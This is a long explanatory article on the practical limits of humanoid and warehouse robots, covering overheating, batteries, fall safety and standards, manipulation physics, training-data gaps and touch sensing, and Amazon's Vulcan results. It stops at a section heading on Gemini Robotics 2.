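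Even a perfect race would be weak evidence that a robot can do useful work. A runner repeats much the same movement, and "the floor doesn't do anything," as Brian Machado of the robotics company Bracket Bot told Understanding AI. Running and dancing are therefore well suited to simulation, whereas most jobs involve objects that slip, bend or spill when a robot touches them. Atlas moves smoothly when it touches only the floor but becomes very slow when it grasps car parts. Long races do show how well motors and batteries hold up under strain, which matters in any job that a robot does on legs.

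### Overheating

The heat in an electric motor rises roughly with the square of the force it produces, so doubling the load on a joint produces about four times as much heat. A motor also heats up while holding a weight still, as a robot's leg motors do when it stands with bent knees. In 2025, researchers from Stanford and Simon Fraser University found that their humanoid's motors tended to overheat after 5 to 10 minutes of continuous use, especially in tasks that required crouching. Understanding AI reports that the robot shut down and collapsed if they ran it for too long.

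The G1 has the same problem. Reyk Knuhtsen of SemiAnalysis said in July 2026 that, a year or two earlier, it could carry a box weighing a couple of kilograms for five minutes at most and then needed 30 to 60 minutes to cool. After design improvements, it can work for five to 15 minutes and then rests for ten, which gives 20 to 36 minutes of work an hour, up from nine at best. Unitree builds its robots to be cheap, and more expensive humanoids may run cooler, but outsiders know less about them.

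One overheated joint can stop a robot. Unitree's four-legged Go2 shuts down when any of its motors reaches about 86 °C, according to *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (2026). A controller can therefore keep a robot going longer by shifting effort away from the hottest joint, even if the robot uses no less energy overall.

*Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (2026) compared two controllers on a four-legged robot that carried 3 kg on its back at walking pace. Under an ordinary controller, the robot's front-left knee overheated after seven minutes. With a controller trained to keep the motors cool, the robot walked for more than 26 minutes, until its battery was empty. The researchers couldn't start both runs at the same motor temperature, but that probably doesn't account for such a large difference.

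Before Inami and colleagues modified the G1, its motors cut out after about 50 metres of running and the robot fell. They penalised strain on the hip motors during training, attached plates to carry heat away, and added software to slow the robot when its motor electronics passed 120 °C. During the 1,500-metre run, the temperature peaked at 119 °C. Half-marathon teams combined liquid and air cooling, which brought joints down from 70–80 °C to around 60 °C, according to People's Daily's *China-developed humanoid robot breaks half-marathon record in Beijing* (2026).

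### Batteries and wear

If the motors stay cool, the battery limits how long a robot can work. A larger battery only partly helps, because carrying the extra weight uses some of the extra energy. Agility's newest humanoid, Digit 5, runs for 90 minutes and recharges in nine minutes, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). At that ratio it could work for almost 22 hours a day. techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage* (2026) gives Digit 4 a two-to-one ratio of running time to charging time, which allows 16 hours. The Digit 5 figures are the company's own specifications, and the first customers will receive the robot in 2027.

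Swapping batteries is even quicker, taking half-marathon crews under ten seconds, and UBTECH's Walker S2 can change its own battery, according to Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World*. Short battery life is therefore manageable in a warehouse with chargers nearby, but a more serious problem on a building site.

Wear is harder to plan for. After some time in the field, several of Agility's robots began falling over when they crouched, but worked normally if they stood up again. Pras Velagapudi, the company's chief technology officer, told Understanding AI that a circuit board in the leg had been flexing slightly with each step. After thousands of steps, crouching pulled a cable loose, and straightening the leg pushed it back in. Short trials with new robots would not have revealed this fault.

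Wires also break if they bend often enough. Reflex, a Brooklyn company that makes a wheeled humanoid, wants its wires to survive at least 20 million bends, Hindustan Times reports. A joint that bends once a second for 20 hours a day would reach that number in about nine months.

### Why a fall is dangerous

A two-legged robot is dynamically stable, meaning it stays up only as long as its motors keep correcting its balance, whereas a statically stable machine, such as a cart on four wheels, stays upright with its power off. Cutting the power is the standard way to make a dangerous machine safe, but it makes a walking robot fall over.

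Agility Robotics had to redesign its safety system around this problem. The company's *Built for the Real World* explains that the third generation of Digit at first had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but the robot fell if it lost contact with the controller. The company later put a safety controller on board and added a "category 1" stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot has come to rest. This deals with lost signals and many software errors, but it can't help if the battery dies without warning or a knee motor fails.

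Size makes a fall much worse. Doubling every dimension of a robot multiplies its weight by eight and the energy of its fall by 16. Digit 5 weighs 129 kg and is 1.81 metres tall. If its centre of mass is about halfway up, a fall to the floor releases roughly 1,100 joules, as much as a 23 kg crate dropped from five metres. The 35 kg G1 would release about a fifth of that.

In July 2026, humanoid makers said they knew of no case in which a humanoid had seriously hurt or killed someone, according to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*. This is only mildly reassuring, because few people yet spend their days near large walking robots. One humanoid had already kicked a small child during a performance in China. The roboticist Rodney Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size walking robot, Scientific American reports.

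### Cages, softer bodies and wheels

All the Digit robots that Agility has deployed with customers so far work inside enclosures, which take up space and rule out jobs in shared aisles. The company designed Digit 5 to work without them. When its sensors detect a person, the robot can walk around them, stop or, if they come very close, sit down, which shortens any fall. Agility calls this "cooperative safety", meaning that robots and people share a space but keep a safe distance. How much work the robot gets done will then depend partly on how often people walk past it.

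Other companies try to make falls less harmful. The German company Neura says its 80 kg humanoid will collapse in on itself instead of toppling over if it can't recover its balance. 1X has made its home robot light and flexible, but the company still excludes families with young children from this year's home tests.

Several manufacturers avoid the problem by using wheels. Dexmate puts the battery and electronics of its robots in a wheeled base, where their weight keeps the machine upright even without power. Wheels are also cheaper to engineer, but they can't climb stairs or cross very uneven ground. The comments by Hurst and Kuindersma suggest that legged robots can't yet climb every staircase reliably either. For work on one level, a wheeled base is usually the better choice.

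### The missing safety standard

Existing safety standards don't fully cover robots that balance actively. According to the proposal for a new standard, on the website of the British manufacturing association MTA, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots, and the one for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving around. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is drafting ISO 25785-1 to address this. It would apply to any industrial mobile robot that could become unstable without power, including two-legged, four-legged and wheeled balancing robots.

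ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026) reports that work on the standard officially began in May 2025, with publication planned for around May 2028. In September 2026 the draft was still under committee review and member countries had yet to vote on it, according to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*. Agility plans to put Digit 5 on general sale by the end of 2027, so robots designed to work outside cages may reach customers before the standard is published.

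Like all ISO standards, this one would be voluntary, but it would give manufacturers an agreed set of requirements that customers, insurers or regulators could insist on before allowing a walking robot out of its enclosure. It would apply only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, not in homes. A separate second part will cover how companies install the robots for particular jobs.

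China has moved faster on standards. Its first six national standards for humanoids take effect in April 2027 and recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). That is about half an adult's strolling pace and less than a twentieth of Tiangong Ultra's average speed over 100 metres.

Home robots come under a different standard, ISO 13482, which ISO is also revising. The proposed update covers how to identify hazards and assess risks but includes no limits or test methods, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). A manufacturer could therefore follow it without showing that its robot stays below any particular speed or force around a child.

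## Why handling objects is harder than moving around

A wheeled base keeps a robot from falling over but doesn't help it pick up a glass. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain classified one of three navigation tasks as in production and the other two as in pilot deployment. Of eleven tasks that involve handling objects, they classified one as in production and the other ten as not yet beyond the lab. This gap comes partly from the physics of contact and partly from a shortage of training data, though where the robots work also matters.

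### Small errors and sudden forces

Rivière and Denain point out that a robot crossing a room can be 10 cm off course without harm, but a hand that is 10 cm off misses the glass it is reaching for. A gripper that opens to 9 cm has only 1 cm to spare on each side of a 7 cm glass, and a plug going into a socket may have only a fraction of a millimetre. On a 70 cm arm, an error of half a degree at the shoulder moves the fingertips by 6 mm, which is more than half the margin for the glass, and the camera's estimate of where the glass stands adds further error.

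These errors matter more once a finger touches something, because every further millimetre then adds force in proportion to the stiffness of the two surfaces. If the stiffness is 10 newtons per millimetre, closing the gripper 1 mm too far adds 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water. Soft rubber pads might cut that to 1 newton, which is why many grippers have flexible fingers.

Friction determines how hard the robot has to squeeze. A surface doesn't slip as long as the sideways force F on it is no more than the friction coefficient μ times the normal force N, which is the force pressing the surfaces together:

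F ≤ μN

A 400-gram glass of water weighs 3.9 newtons, so two fingers holding it from opposite sides must each support about 2 newtons.

| Minimum squeeze per finger | Held still | Lifted with an acceleration of 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Dry glass (μ = 0.4) | 4.9 N | 5.9 N |
| Wet glass (μ = 0.2) | 9.8 N | 11.8 N |

A grip of 6 newtons is therefore just enough to lift the glass when it is dry, but the glass would slip out when wet. Squeezing everything with 12 newtons wouldn't work either, because that could crumple a paper cup. Slipping also tends to get worse once it starts, since friction is usually lower between surfaces that are already sliding. Wheels also rely on friction, but the robot's own weight presses them against the floor, whereas a hand has to supply the force itself and adjust it for each object.

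### Hidden properties, soft objects and permanent mistakes

A camera can't measure weight, stiffness or friction directly, so a closed milk carton looks the same full or empty. The robot's hand also blocks the view of the surfaces it is holding, just when their position matters most. A delivery robot has blind spots too, but it can usually roll forward and look again. Scientific American gives the example of finding one shirt in a packed gym bag, which people do by feeling for textures and shapes without taking everything out.

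Soft objects add another difficulty because they change shape when a robot touches them. Six numbers describe the position of a rigid block, three for where it is and three for how it is turned. Tracking a towel as a grid of 20 by 20 points takes 1,200 numbers, and all of them may change when the robot lifts a corner. A pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water each respond differently to lifting, as Understanding AI notes, so learning to lift one teaches a robot little about lifting the others.

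Finally, handling mistakes are often permanent. A robot frying an egg can stop and wait for help, as a delivery robot does, but the egg keeps cooking. Rivière and Denain consider cooking especially hard partly for this reason.

### Why simulators reproduce floors better than cloth

Training in simulation has worked very well for walking, because randomly varying a few settings, such as the floor's friction, covers much of what a robot's feet will meet. *VIRAL* (2025), which describes training humanoids in simulation to walk and handle objects, concludes that researchers have found such a "sweet spot" for walking but not for handling objects.

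Connectors are difficult to simulate because the gap between plug and socket is so small. Simulators usually represent an object's surface as a mesh of flat facets, often simplified to save computing time. If the simplification shifts the surface of a plug by 0.3 mm and the real gap is 0.1 mm, the simulated plug may jam where the real one would slide in. According to *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), most simulators also treat objects as mainly rigid and simplify friction and soft materials to reduce computation.

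Cloth, cables and soft bodies need different physical models from a connector. With the toolkit in *RoboSimStudio* (2026), a user builds a scene, compares the simulated motion with the real motion and adjusts the material settings until the two look alike. *RoboSimStudio* includes 18 tasks built this way. Tuning by eye is practical for that many tasks but much less practical for everything in a kitchen.

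Randomly varying friction in simulation, which works for walking, also helps less with handling. A robot can cross both rough and slippery floors with one careful gait, but no single grip suits both a wet glass and a paper cup. The robot has to find out which it is holding, which may require a sense of touch. The simulator then has to model the touch sensor as well as the object. The review *Tactile-Based Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes a common workaround: reducing the touch signal to simple facts, such as whether a finger is in contact. Some skills that depend mainly on an object's shape transfer to real robots with little or no adjustment, but reliable transfer of touch-based handling in general remains unsolved.

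### The 100,000-year data gap

If simulators can't supply enough realistic practice, developers need recordings of real handling, and very few existed until recently. Language models learn from text that people wrote for their own reasons, and driverless cars record data on every trip, but hardly anyone had a reason to record how their hands moved and how much force they used while washing up.

In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (August 2025), Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated the size of the shortage of robot training data. He calculated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train large AI models. The largest set of teleoperated robot data reported by then covered about one year.

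A rough calculation gives a similar figure. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) puts the training data for Meta's Llama language model at 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). That is about 11 trillion words. Reading them nonstop at 250 words a minute would take about 86,000 years.

The estimate gives a useful sense of scale, but it isn't a forecast. An hour of robot data, with video and the position of every motor, contains far more information than an hour of reading, though much of it is repetitive. Nobody knows how much data a general-purpose robot needs. Goldberg expects it to need more than a chatbot because he considers physical skills more complex than language. His remark that such a robot would take 100,000 years assumes that data collection continues at current rates, but those rates have already risen sharply.

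### Where more data could come from

Teleoperation gives the most directly usable data, because it records exactly what the robot's motors did. But eight hours of work produces only eight hours of data, as Goldberg says in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025). Operators also feel little of what the robot touches, so they can't easily demonstrate a delicate grip.

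Goldberg prefers to get robots working with conventional engineering and then have them learn from the data they collect. He has a commercial interest in this approach because he co-founded Ambi Robotics, but it has produced a lot of data. The company's machines collected 22 years' worth in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages. These data lack variety, though, because they come from robots that sort packages.

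Filming people is much cheaper. 易 (2026) reports in *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* that workers in one Chinese clothing factory earn an extra 10 yuan (about $1.40) an hour for wearing head cameras. The online retailer JD.com plans to collect ten million hours of such video within two years, with the help of up to 600,000 people. Micro1, a Californian company, receives more than 160,000 hours a month from people filming their chores, according to Yang (2026) in *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*. Its vice president of robotics data thinks robots will probably need billions of hours. One billion hours is about 114,000 years, so this guess is at least as large as Goldberg's estimate. The founder of another data company told CNN that only about half of the footage people submit is usable.

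Goldberg objects that software can't recover precise finger movements from the flat images in online video. Newer collections partly avoid this problem by tracking the hands during filming. In November 2026, Nvidia released 100,000 hours of tracked recordings from a collection of one million hours (O'Shei, 2026, *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*). These recordings still contain no touch or force data, but they appear to be useful anyway. 易 reports that Nvidia trained its GR00T 2 robot model on more than 400,000 hours of first-person video, and that average progress on 72 tasks rose from 50% to 70%.

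Wearable and handheld devices can record more than a camera can. Generalist's *GEN-1* describes a robot model trained on over half a million hours of physical interaction. According to The Robot Report, people wearing low-cost devices supplied the data for the base model, and none of it came from robots.

Some devices also record touch. In *TacClaw-Infinity*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 handheld grippers with fingertip sensors to more than 50 places, including homes, shops and factories, and collected over 10,000 hours of data. They designed the gripper so users could feel what they were holding. In a blindfold test, people noticed contact at about 12 grams of force, compared with 50 and 204 grams for two other designs. Someone who can't feel a light touch will squeeze too hard, and a robot trained on that data will learn to do the same. *Learning Heterogeneous Tactile Representation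 for General Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) adds 4,983 hours, two thirds from people wearing touch-sensing gloves and the rest from teleoperated robot hands.

| Data | Hours | Years of continuous recording |
|---|---|---|
| Goldberg's estimate for AI models' text and images | 876 million | 100,000 |
| JD.com's target for video | 10 million | 1,140 |
| Nvidia's full collection of tracked video | 1 million | 114 |
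| Generalist's physical interaction data | over 500,000 | over 57 |
| Ambi's package robots | about 193,000 | 22 |
| TacClaw-Infinity, with touch | over 10,000 | over 1.1 |
| Gloves and robot hands, with touch | 4,983 | 0.6 |

An hour of video is less useful than an hour of robot data, so the rows are not directly comparable. But the table shows that the gap is closing much faster for video than for touch. Nvidia's video collection alone is about 100 times the size of TacClaw-Infinity.

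### Can a robot learn dexterity without touch?

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Rodney Brooks, whose companies developed the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued that humanoids can't learn to use their hands well by watching people, however much footage companies collect. He was responding mainly to Figure and Tesla, which had both announced plans to train their humanoids on video.

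He argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text after engineers had worked out which parts of the raw signal mattered and how to represent them. Speech recognition, for example, builds on decades of work by telephone engineers on compressing voices while keeping them understandable. Nobody has done comparable work for touch, and people have no established way to record it or play it back.

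Brooks then argues that human dexterity depends on touch. The hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. In one video from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University, a woman picks up a match and lights it in seven seconds. In another, with her fingertips numbed, she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long. Brooks concludes that if dexterity depends on information that video doesn't contain, more video can't produce it.

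The match test supports a weaker conclusion, because the woman did light the match. Numb fingertips made her slow and clumsy but didn't make the task impossible. But unlike a robot trained only on video, she could still feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand, and she had a lifetime of practice with working fingertips.

### Skills learned from cameras alone

Three months after Brooks's essay, Physical Intelligence taught robots to turn a key in a lock, spread peanut butter and wash a greasy pan, all tasks from Benjie Holson's Humanoid Olympics. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson said he had expected the key and the peanut butter to require force sensing, but the robots managed without it, using cameras on their wrists, close to the fingers. When a robot presses a knife onto bread, the camera shows the knife tilting and the bread squashing,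 and from those images the model can learn how hard to press.

This disproves the strongest version of Brooks's claim, that robots need touch for any task requiring delicate force. It is much weaker evidence that cameras are enough for everyday work. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports an average success rate of 52%, with under nine hours of fine-tuning data for most tasks. The company didn't try to maximize the success rate, so 52% isn't the limit for cameras. But Holson warns that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make the robot fail.

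### What fingertip sensors add

Researchers at the Toyota Research Institute tested the value of touch more directly. Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026), in *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*, trained a robot arm with and without data from pads on its fingers, using the same demonstrations each time. Each pad measures pressure at 512 points. In the 1,000 trials, touch made no difference to moving a rigid block but helped a great deal when the camera couldn't see the contact. These are the success rates with a wrist camera in use:

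| Task | Cameras only | Cameras and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Put a rigid block in a box | 60% | 60% |
| Put a sponge in a box without squashing it | 76% | 88% |
| Push a straw through a lid | 43% | 65% |
| Insert a plug | 33% | 50% |
| Wipe a whiteboard | 47% | 65% |
| Take a marker out of an opaque bag | 50% | 72% |

The experiment gives some support to both sides. Without touch, adding a wrist camera raised success on the last three tasks by 18 to 28 percentage points, so a close-up view supplies some of the missing information, as Holson suggests. But the robot did better still with touch and no wrist camera, succeeding with the opaque bag 82% of the time, compared with 50% with a wrist camera and no touch. For the plug, the advantage of touch was small enough to be chance. The tests used one arm, one type of sensor and one training method, so the exact percentages may not apply to other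 robots.

Even with both kinds of sensor, the robot failed to insert the plug half the time, so touch sensors alone don't solve the problem. How the robot learns to use them also matters. In *Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling from Human Demonstrations for Dexterous Manipulation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a robot on robot demonstrations and 1,000 human demonstrations per task, the latter recorded with touch-sensing gloves. The five tasks included turning a single page, screwing in a light bulb and sorting similar-looking balls by material. Their robot succeeded in 70% of trials on average, compared with 29% for the best existing method they tested, which also used touch. Results were still improving when they had used all the human demonstrations.

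Touch may also be more important for learning a skill than for carrying it out. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) describes using a model with touch sensors to train one with only cameras. This raised the camera-only robot's average success rate on four real tasks from 50% to 72.5%. A robot trained this way could work without fingertip sensors, which Holson describes as more expensive and delicate than cameras, but someone would still have to record touch during training.

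*EgoTac* (2026) tries to avoid even that by estimating touch from ordinary first-person video. Its model learned from 5.7 million images paired with contact or force data. If the estimates are accurate enough, they could make existing video much more useful. They are likely to be least reliable when the image has few clues about touch, such as when a hand is inside a bag.

Brooks was right that touch matters, and robots with touch sensors get the best results on tasks where the contact is hidden from view. His claim that people have no way to record touch is less true now than it was in 2025. But different sensors still produce different kinds of signal, so developers can't simply pool touch recordings as they can pool text.

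### How much depends on the setting

Some handling tasks are further along than some tasks that involve moving around. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that picks and stows thousands of kinds of item, is in production, while robots that deliver food or carry people through buildings are still at the pilot stage. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse arms like Vulcan succeed more than 99% of the time.

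Vulcan works in a setting that Amazon controls. People stay out of its work area, the shelves are always in the same place, and a worker steps in when the arm can't handle an item. A delivery robot, by contrast, has to cope with whatever is on the pavement. The ratings are therefore for an easy version of handling and a hard version of navigation, and a controlled setting can outweigh the extra difficulty of handling objects.

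It is fairer to compare the two abilities in the same setting, such as the home, which is cluttered and constantly changing for every robot. Robots that clean floors or mow lawns, which mostly move around, already make up a market of about $10 billion a year. None of the six household tasks that Rivière and Denain assessed, all of which involve handling objects, had reached even the pilot stage by February 2026. So a controlled setting explains why some picking arms are ahead of delivery robots, but not why robots can vacuum a living room more reliably than they can tidy it.

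## Grasping: picking objects up and putting them down

Only a few thousand of Amazon's million-plus robots can pick up a product or parcel. Scott Dresser, a vice president in its robotics business, gave that figure in October 2026, according to Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026). Amazon has published unusually detailed results for one of these robots, the shelf-picking arm Vulcan. In early 2025, Vulcan completed about seven in ten requests from Amazon's software, and the rest went back to people.

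### From contests to production

Amazon held its first Picking Challenge in Seattle in 2015. Each robot had 20 minutes to take 12 items from a shelf, and the teams knew all 25 possible products in advance. The winner, from the Technische Universität Berlin, picked ten correctly. Correll, Bekris and colleagues (2016) report in *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* that all 26 teams together picked only 36 correctly, and about half scored zero. Most sensors failed on a pencil cup made of black wire mesh. Only nine teams used suction, but eight of those were among the 13 that scored any points.

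Later contests added unfamiliar products and stowing, which means putting items into storage. In 2017 teams saw half of the 32 items only 45 minutes before their run, so they could no longer rely on software trained in advance for each product. The winning robot succeeded in 72% of its grasps and took 30 seconds per attempt, according to Park, Kulick and colleagues in *Vulcan Pick*.

The next advance was to learn from robots already at work. Amazon's Robin arms lift parcels from a jumbled pile and place them on mobile robots. Engineers first used simple rules, such as starting with the largest parcel. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (2023) describes a model that learned from 394,000 real picks to predict which grasps would work. Huxiu reports that in a test with about 1.16 million picks for each method, the model succeeded 93.73% of the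 time, compared with 92.28% for the best rule, which is almost a fifth fewer failures. The Robin fleet was handling up to five million parcels a day, and at that volume this gain would prevent about 72,500 failed picks daily.

### How Vulcan finds an item and plans a grasp

Vulcan's job is harder than Robin's because Vulcan has to take a specific product from a crowded fabric shelf. Each compartment typically holds two to eight items behind elastic bands that keep them from falling out.

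Before a mobile robot brings the shelf over, software examines earlier photos of the compartment. It sends a request to Vulcan only if the product is recognisable and unobstructed, has room to move, and has a surface that suction can hold. Without this check, Vulcan found no safe way to pick the item in more than 60% of requests. The check reduced that share to below 20%.

At the station, one arm hooks the bands out of the way and a camera on a second arm photographs the contents. A neural network trained on more than 200,000 hand-labelled images outlines each item and marks those that lie under or behind others. Another network compares the outlines with stored product photos. It has only a handful of products to choose between, because the warehouse records what is in each compartment, but it can still confuse black earbuds with white ones in the same packaging. Depth measurements can also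 fail on transparent and shiny items, because the camera projects a pattern of light that can pass through clear plastic or reflect off foil in the wrong direction.

The software then builds a 3D model of the compartment and looks for flat patches on the target. It generates about 1,000 suction positions per item, some tilted by up to 15 degrees, and discards any that would cause a collision or touch a neighbouring item. It ranks the rest by how evenly the suction cup would meet the surface and how close it would be to the item's centre, since an off-centre grip lets the item twist loose. Planning often fails when an item's narrow side faces outwards or when something is blocking it.

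### Suction or fingers

Suction needs access to only one face of an item, which suits a packed shelf, while fingers need room on two sides. The pull of a suction cup is the pressure difference ΔP between the outside air and the inside of the cup, multiplied by the sealed area A:

F = ΔP × A

A suction cup 4 cm across with a pressure difference of 50 kilopascals pulls with about 63 newtons, nearly three times the weight of the heaviest item Vulcan accepts (2.27 kg). If air leaks in through a wrinkled bag and the difference falls to 10 kilopascals, the cup can hold only about 1.3 kg. *Design and Development of an automated Robotic Pick & Stow System* (2017) notes that the object must cover the whole suction opening, which rules out many small items. Suction can also lift a book by its cover and leave the pages hanging.

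Fingers can grip mesh and other surfaces that are too leaky for suction, but they can crush things. Many contest teams therefore combined fingers with suction. Amazon instead uses them at different stages. A suction cup pulls the item off the shelf onto a conveyor, and an arm with two flat fingers then puts it in a container.

### Lifting one item and putting it down

A pressure sensor shows whether the suction cup has sealed, and a force sensor shows whether the item has caught on something. If the grip fails, the arm can try again up to three times. The first attempt often pushes the item aside, so the camera tracks everything in the compartment ten times a second and the software plans a new grasp for the new position. These corrections raised the success rate from 86% to 91% and cut failures by about a third.

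Vulcan's pressure sensor can't detect whether a second item is coming out too. When a robot lifts something straight up out of a box, gravity holds the other items down. Vulcan pulls items out sideways, so friction can drag a neighbouring item along. If the camera shows another item about to leave the shelf, the arm pushes both back. Even so, 121 of 5,157 attempts, or 2.3%, brought out more than one item.

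Catching such mistakes afterwards is difficult. BTW Media reports that a basic detector, tested on a public set of Amazon's images, found 34% of multiple picks and wrongly flagged 5% of good picks. Vulcan makes 23 multiple picks in every 1,000, so the detector would catch about eight of them and raise about 49 false alarms.

To place an item, the second arm photographs the container, divides the space into 1 cm cubes and chooses a position well away from the other contents. Items can still roll or settle after the robot lets go. In the laboratory tests of *OPA-Pack* (2025), 11% of placed objects shifted sideways by more than 2 cm, so the robot scanned the container again before packing the next object.

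### Where requests fail

Park and colleagues tracked every request sent to the robot from January to March 2025.

| Stage | Requests lost | Requests remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the robot | – | 6,561 |
| System fault | 41 | 6,520 |
| Opening the elastic bands | 117 | 6,403 |
| Planning the pick | 1,246 | 5,157 |
| Taking the item out | 467 | 4,690 |

Vulcan completed 90.9% of the picks it attempted, but 71.5% of all the requests it received. The lower figure better reflects how much work the robot saves, and even that excludes requests that an earlier check had sent to people.

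Most failed attempts left the item on the shelf. About 3% of attempts ended worse, such as with an item dropped, damaged or wrongly taken. Even a cautious decision not to try adds to traffic on the warehouse floor, because a mobile robot then has to carry the whole shelf to a person.

The trial was also small. The station ran about six hours each weekday and received just over 12,000 requests in six months, or roughly 15 an hour.

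### Stowing by touch

Amazon has tested a separate Vulcan machine, built for stowing, on a much larger scale. It grips each item between two paddles with built-in conveyor belts, pushes the shelf's contents aside with a thin metal plank if necessary, and feeds the item into the gap. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) analysed 100,000 attempts in a working warehouse.

| Outcome | All attempts | Enough space already | Contents pushed aside first |
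|---|---|---|---|
| Stowed correctly | 85.9% | 90.7% | 66.7% |
| Not stowed, but still safely held | 9.3% | 5.7% | 23.7% |
| Dropped, damaged or other defect | 4.8% | 3.6% | 9.7% |

Industrial robots have traditionally either made an emergency stop or smashed through when they hit something unexpected, according to Aaron Parness, a director of applied science at Amazon. Vulcan instead uses contact to measure how much room it has. Camera-only estimates of that room were 36 mm too low on average, partly because cameras can't show how far soft items will compress. Force readings from earlier pushes removed almost all of that bias, but individual estimates were still often wrong by 30 mm or more.

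Touch sensing works less well with floppy items, which don't transmit force consistently. One bagged soft toy caught on the edge of a compartment, bent downwards and fell, and the robot's sensors didn't detect the problem. The paddles also squeeze everything with the same 80 newtons, nearly seven times what the wet glass in the previous section needed. Crushed lightweight boxes accounted for 10% of the damage.

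The robots stowed 224 items an hour in March 2025, about 8% fewer than the 243 stowed by people on the same floor. Two months later Parness said Vulcan was slightly faster than the average person, according to Inbound Logistics' *Enter*. Vulcan may have improved after the March figures. Amazon's target is 300 items an hour, for 80% of the items in a warehouse. In 2025 Amazon estimated that Vulcan could handle about 75% of item types, Chain Store Age reports.

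Defects matter more than speed here. One person unpacks and checks items for three robots, which together stow about 672 an hour. At the measured rate, they would also cause about 38 defects an hour. If each took two minutes to fix, the repairs would occupy more than one extra person full time. Output would fall to about 300 items per hour of human work, only about a fifth more than stowing by hand. Halving the defects would raise it to about 410. The comparison leaves out the items people drop when stowing by hand, so the robots' real advantage is probably somewhat larger. But the calculation supports Hudson and colleagues' view that further expansion depends mainly on reducing defects.

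### Is warehouse picking 99% reliable?

Amazon's figures for Vulcan are well below the 99% or more, possibly 99.9%, that roboticists quoted to Rivière and Denain. The robot may have improved in the year between its trials and the interviews. The interviewees may also have been thinking of simpler machines, or counting a job as successful if the robot recovered from an error or safely handed the job over. Only 0.24% of Vulcan's stowing attempts damaged anything, so it does exceed 99% by that narrow measure. The interview figure is plausible for boxes and parcels, but no published results support it for mixed products on crowded shelves.

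Rivière and Denain's production rating also fits Vulcan less well than it fits other machines. Leonida (2025) reports in *Amazon’s Vulcan Robot is Set to Revolutionize Order Fulfillment* that the trial in Spokane, Washington, had grown from six robots to 30 by June 2025. Dresser expects wider use in 2027. Amazon plans to more than double its total number of robot arms in 2026, but it doesn't keep every design. It announced Blue Jay, a system of several coordinated arms, in October 2025 and had stopped using it by the following February, according to an update to Greenawalt's *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology* (2025).

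The stronger example of a production robot is Stretch, a mobile arm from Boston Dynamics that unloads heavy cardboard boxes from containers onto conveyor belts. It is fully commercially available, works in Gap's warehouses and appears to be faster than people. Rivière and Denain estimate its price at $300,000 to $500,000. Boxes vary in weight, but they are stiff and have large flat sides, so Stretch avoids most of Vulcan's difficulties. Stretch is autonomous only while unloading, and an employee has to bring it to the right place.

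### A more flexible robot in a pharmacy warehouse

The Chinese company Galbot makes wheeled humanoids, which could in principle do a wider range of jobs than Vulcan or Stretch. In May 2026 a reporter for Understanding AI watched one take boxes off a shelf in a pharmaceutical warehouse and drop them into a chute for delivery workers. It took about 40 seconds per item, or about 90 items an hour. Galbot said newer installations were twice as fast, which would still be slower than Vulcan stows items.

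Galbot also had to train the robot for every new product, which the company said took five minutes. That is manageable in a pharmacy, but training it on the million or more products in a single Amazon warehouse would take about nine and a half years nonstop. Vulcan has a less versatile body, but it can pick products it has never handled, using stored photos and records of their size and weight.

### What a home lacks

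These robots all work in places set up for them, sometimes down to the lighting. Vulcan's stowing station has lamps producing about 22,000 lumens, as much as 27 household bulbs, and its picking station uses five arms. A home robot has to work in whatever light there is, probably with two arms.

Vulcan's containers are also familiar, because its shelves have standard compartments and a database lists what is in each one. A kitchen drawer has no such list, so a robot looking for a corkscrew would have to identify every object. But a home contains far fewer kinds of object than a warehouse. At Galbot's rate of five minutes per object, training a robot on 500 household items would take about 42 hours, though the robot would still have to find them in new positions, half hidden or dirty.

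The goal in a warehouse is also simple, since the robot only has to move a given item into a given container. To tidy a room, a robot has to decide where dozens of things belong and place many of them more carefully than it would drop an item into a chute.

Warehouses pay workers to take over when a robot fails, but at home the person who takes over is usually the owner, who bought the robot to avoid doing the job.

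## Dexterous manipulation: insertion, tools and robot hands

Plugging in a cable or tying a knot takes much more finesse than dropping an item into a warehouse container, and robots' results on such tasks vary widely. In July 2026, Google DeepMind published scores for a humanoid with five-fingered hands. It succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in.

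### Gemini Robotics 2

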